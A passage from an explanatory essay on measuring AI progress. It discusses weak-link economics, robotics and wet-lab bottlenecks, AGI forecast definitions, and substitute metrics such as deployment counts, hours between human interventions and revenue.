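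The case for extending the correlation is much stronger for written biology. The same language models are tested on biology and mathematics, and the same companies work on both. Newer models have done better than older ones on BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's test of analysing biological data. But wet-lab results also depend on people's manual skill and materials, and in the trial of 153 beginners, models' strong scores on written tests didn't guarantee a clear benefit in the lab.

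### The slowest necessary skill

Some economists argue that an average is the wrong summary in the first place, because real work needs many skills and the slowest one limits the result. Suppose a research project spends 70% of its time at a computer and 30% in a laboratory. If AI makes the computer work s times as fast and the laboratory work t times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.7/s + 0.3/t)

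times as fast. With computer work ten times as fast and laboratory work unchanged, the project is 2.7 times as fast, although the weighted average of the two speed-ups is 7.3. Doubling the speed of the computer work again raises 2.7 only to 3.0, while doubling the speed of the laboratory work instead raises it to 4.5. Even instant computer work couldn't get past 3.3.

Economists call such limiting steps weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth won't accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late. METR likewise expects the date and speed of automation, in AI research or the whole economy, to depend on how fast AI improves at the skills it acquires last.

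In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the same kinds of task. Automating a task therefore speeds up productivity growth in that task. Overall growth then depends on how many tasks have been automated, which an index of AI's best skills doesn't measure.

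Critics of the paper mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), reports that the paper's fastest scenario has economic growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, but predicts at least 30% because they expect automation to come earlier. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), quotes a much lower result from the same paper, with output only 4% higher by 2040. He attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously they take weak links. Many of the remaining weak links are physical, so reliable data on robotic manipulation over time would be useful evidence.

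The argument that the slowest skill limits progress is strongest for a single project whose steps must happen in order. People can often keep doing the slow step, and a company can hire more of them or run several projects at once. A laboratory can also design its work around existing machines, as warehouses have done. The slowest skill therefore limits full automation more than it limits the benefits of AI.

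### AI research, the economy and biological risk

Leaving out robots is probably a small error in a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, because most of that work happens on computers. If the measured domains should get 95% of the weight, average growth in the worked example would be 14.5 points a year, and the missed acceleration would add only half a point. The more serious omissions are likely to be skills such as choosing a worthwhile experiment, which are hard to grade even though they involve no physical work. Robots would matter more if progress came to depend on building data centres and chip factories faster.

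Physical work makes up a far larger share of economic output than of AI benchmarks. METR expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an average over software tasks is a poor estimate for the whole economy. Economic models can also leave out robots. In scenarios published by Anthropic, AI may directly affect management, professional, sales and office jobs, while construction workers and electricians are not directly exposed. This simplification is reasonable while robots remain limited, but someone who combined these scenarios with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would miss an acceleration in robotics in both the measure of progress and its predicted effects.

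An average score could overstate or understate biological risk. A person trying to cause harm would need several skills, and weak laboratory skills could stop someone who had excellent written advice, so a high average would overstate the danger. Jones warns that weak links may also speed up AI's risks even as they slow its benefits, because damaging one essential link can be enough to do great harm. His example is an AI superhuman only at software engineering, which someone could misuse to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Its average would understate the danger because most of its other scores would be low. Risk assessors need to know how well AI can help with each critical step, and whether anything else can supply the steps it can't help with.

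The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) used in a forecast often determines how much each kind of task counts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

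A system could meet the definition while robots still failed to cook dinner, and a breakthrough in robotic manipulation wouldn't directly bring that system closer. Because the definition covers every non-physical skill, the date depends on the slowest one to develop. An average of software and mathematics scores is therefore a weak guide to the date, even though the definition gives physical work almost no weight.

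### Counting deployments

Without a good benchmark, researchers can look at how people use AI systems. Counting the robots at work, or the sites that use them, shows whether customers find them useful outside a demonstration. These counts also reflect difficulties that benchmarks leave out, such as unreliable networks and untidy rooms.

A company could go from 1,000 towel-folding robots to 10,000 because the hardware got cheaper or investors paid for expansion, without any change in the policy that controls them. Some of the robots might also be remotely controlled. Counting the different jobs that robots do without remote control would measure ability better than counting robots, though a company would have some freedom in deciding what counts as a different job.

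Deployment also lags behind capability. Epoch AI gives the example of email: language models can write a reasonable message in seconds, but often without access to the user's schedule, preferences or earlier conversations. If companies connect models to calendars and records, use could rise quickly even if the models stay the same. Similarly, a laboratory might wait years to buy equipment that lets an AI system run experiments it could already plan.

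### Hours between human interventions

For robots, the best of these substitutes is probably the average time between human interventions. It measures reliability during real work, and it has no ceiling. A success rate can hardly improve after 99.9%, but the time between interventions can go from ten hours to a hundred and then a thousand. METR used a similar measure, the time between failures, to calculate a doubling time for Tesla's self-driving software without estimating how long each task takes a person.

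The main danger is mistaking a change in a robot's work for a change in its ability. Suppose a robot needs help every 20 hours on easy jobs and every two hours on hard ones. If it divides its time equally between them, it needs help about every 3.6 hours on average. If its owner cuts the hard jobs to 10% of its time, that interval rises to about 10.5 hours, although the robot is no better. A company that moves an improved robot to harder jobs could see the interval fall.

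A robot that needs help once every 100 garments can also double its hours between interventions by folding at half the speed. Counting garments instead of hours removes that problem, but companies would still need a common rule for when a person should step in. Short trials leave a lot of uncertainty too. DYNA Robotics' napkin run lasted 24 hours without an intervention, but a robot that needed help every eight hours on average would have about a 5% chance of running that long without help.

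In a wet lab, the equivalent would be the number of experiments an automated system completes before a scientist has to correct it. This measure could work well for routine experiments, but it would be misleading for exploratory research, where a scientist may step in because the results are interesting.

### Revenue

Revenue is a crude way to put different abilities on one scale and weight them, because it is all measured in dollars and customers decide how much each ability is worth. Epoch AI hopes that a point on the ECI might eventually translate into an amount of revenue, which would make an acceleration in the index easier to interpret. Revenue from robots and biology could then be compared with revenue from chatbots and programming tools.

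Revenue depends on price as well as use. If a company halves its price and sells 50% more, its revenue falls by a quarter while use grows. Some of the most valuable systems hardly appear in revenue figures. For example, anyone can look up AlphaFold's predicted structures for free. In robotics, revenue also comes from motors, maintenance and sometimes the work of remote operators, so it can grow even if the robots' control policies don't improve.

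Revenue can also make progress appear to accelerate when ability is improving steadily. In METR's early results, the best model's time horizon was about an hour at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. Epoch AI estimates that it would have been under a minute at 99%, though data at such high success rates are too limited for a firm figure. A business that needs 99% reliability might buy nothing for years and then a great deal within months, once models could do its tasks that reliably. The jump would be economically important, but the technology could have been improving at the same rate all along.
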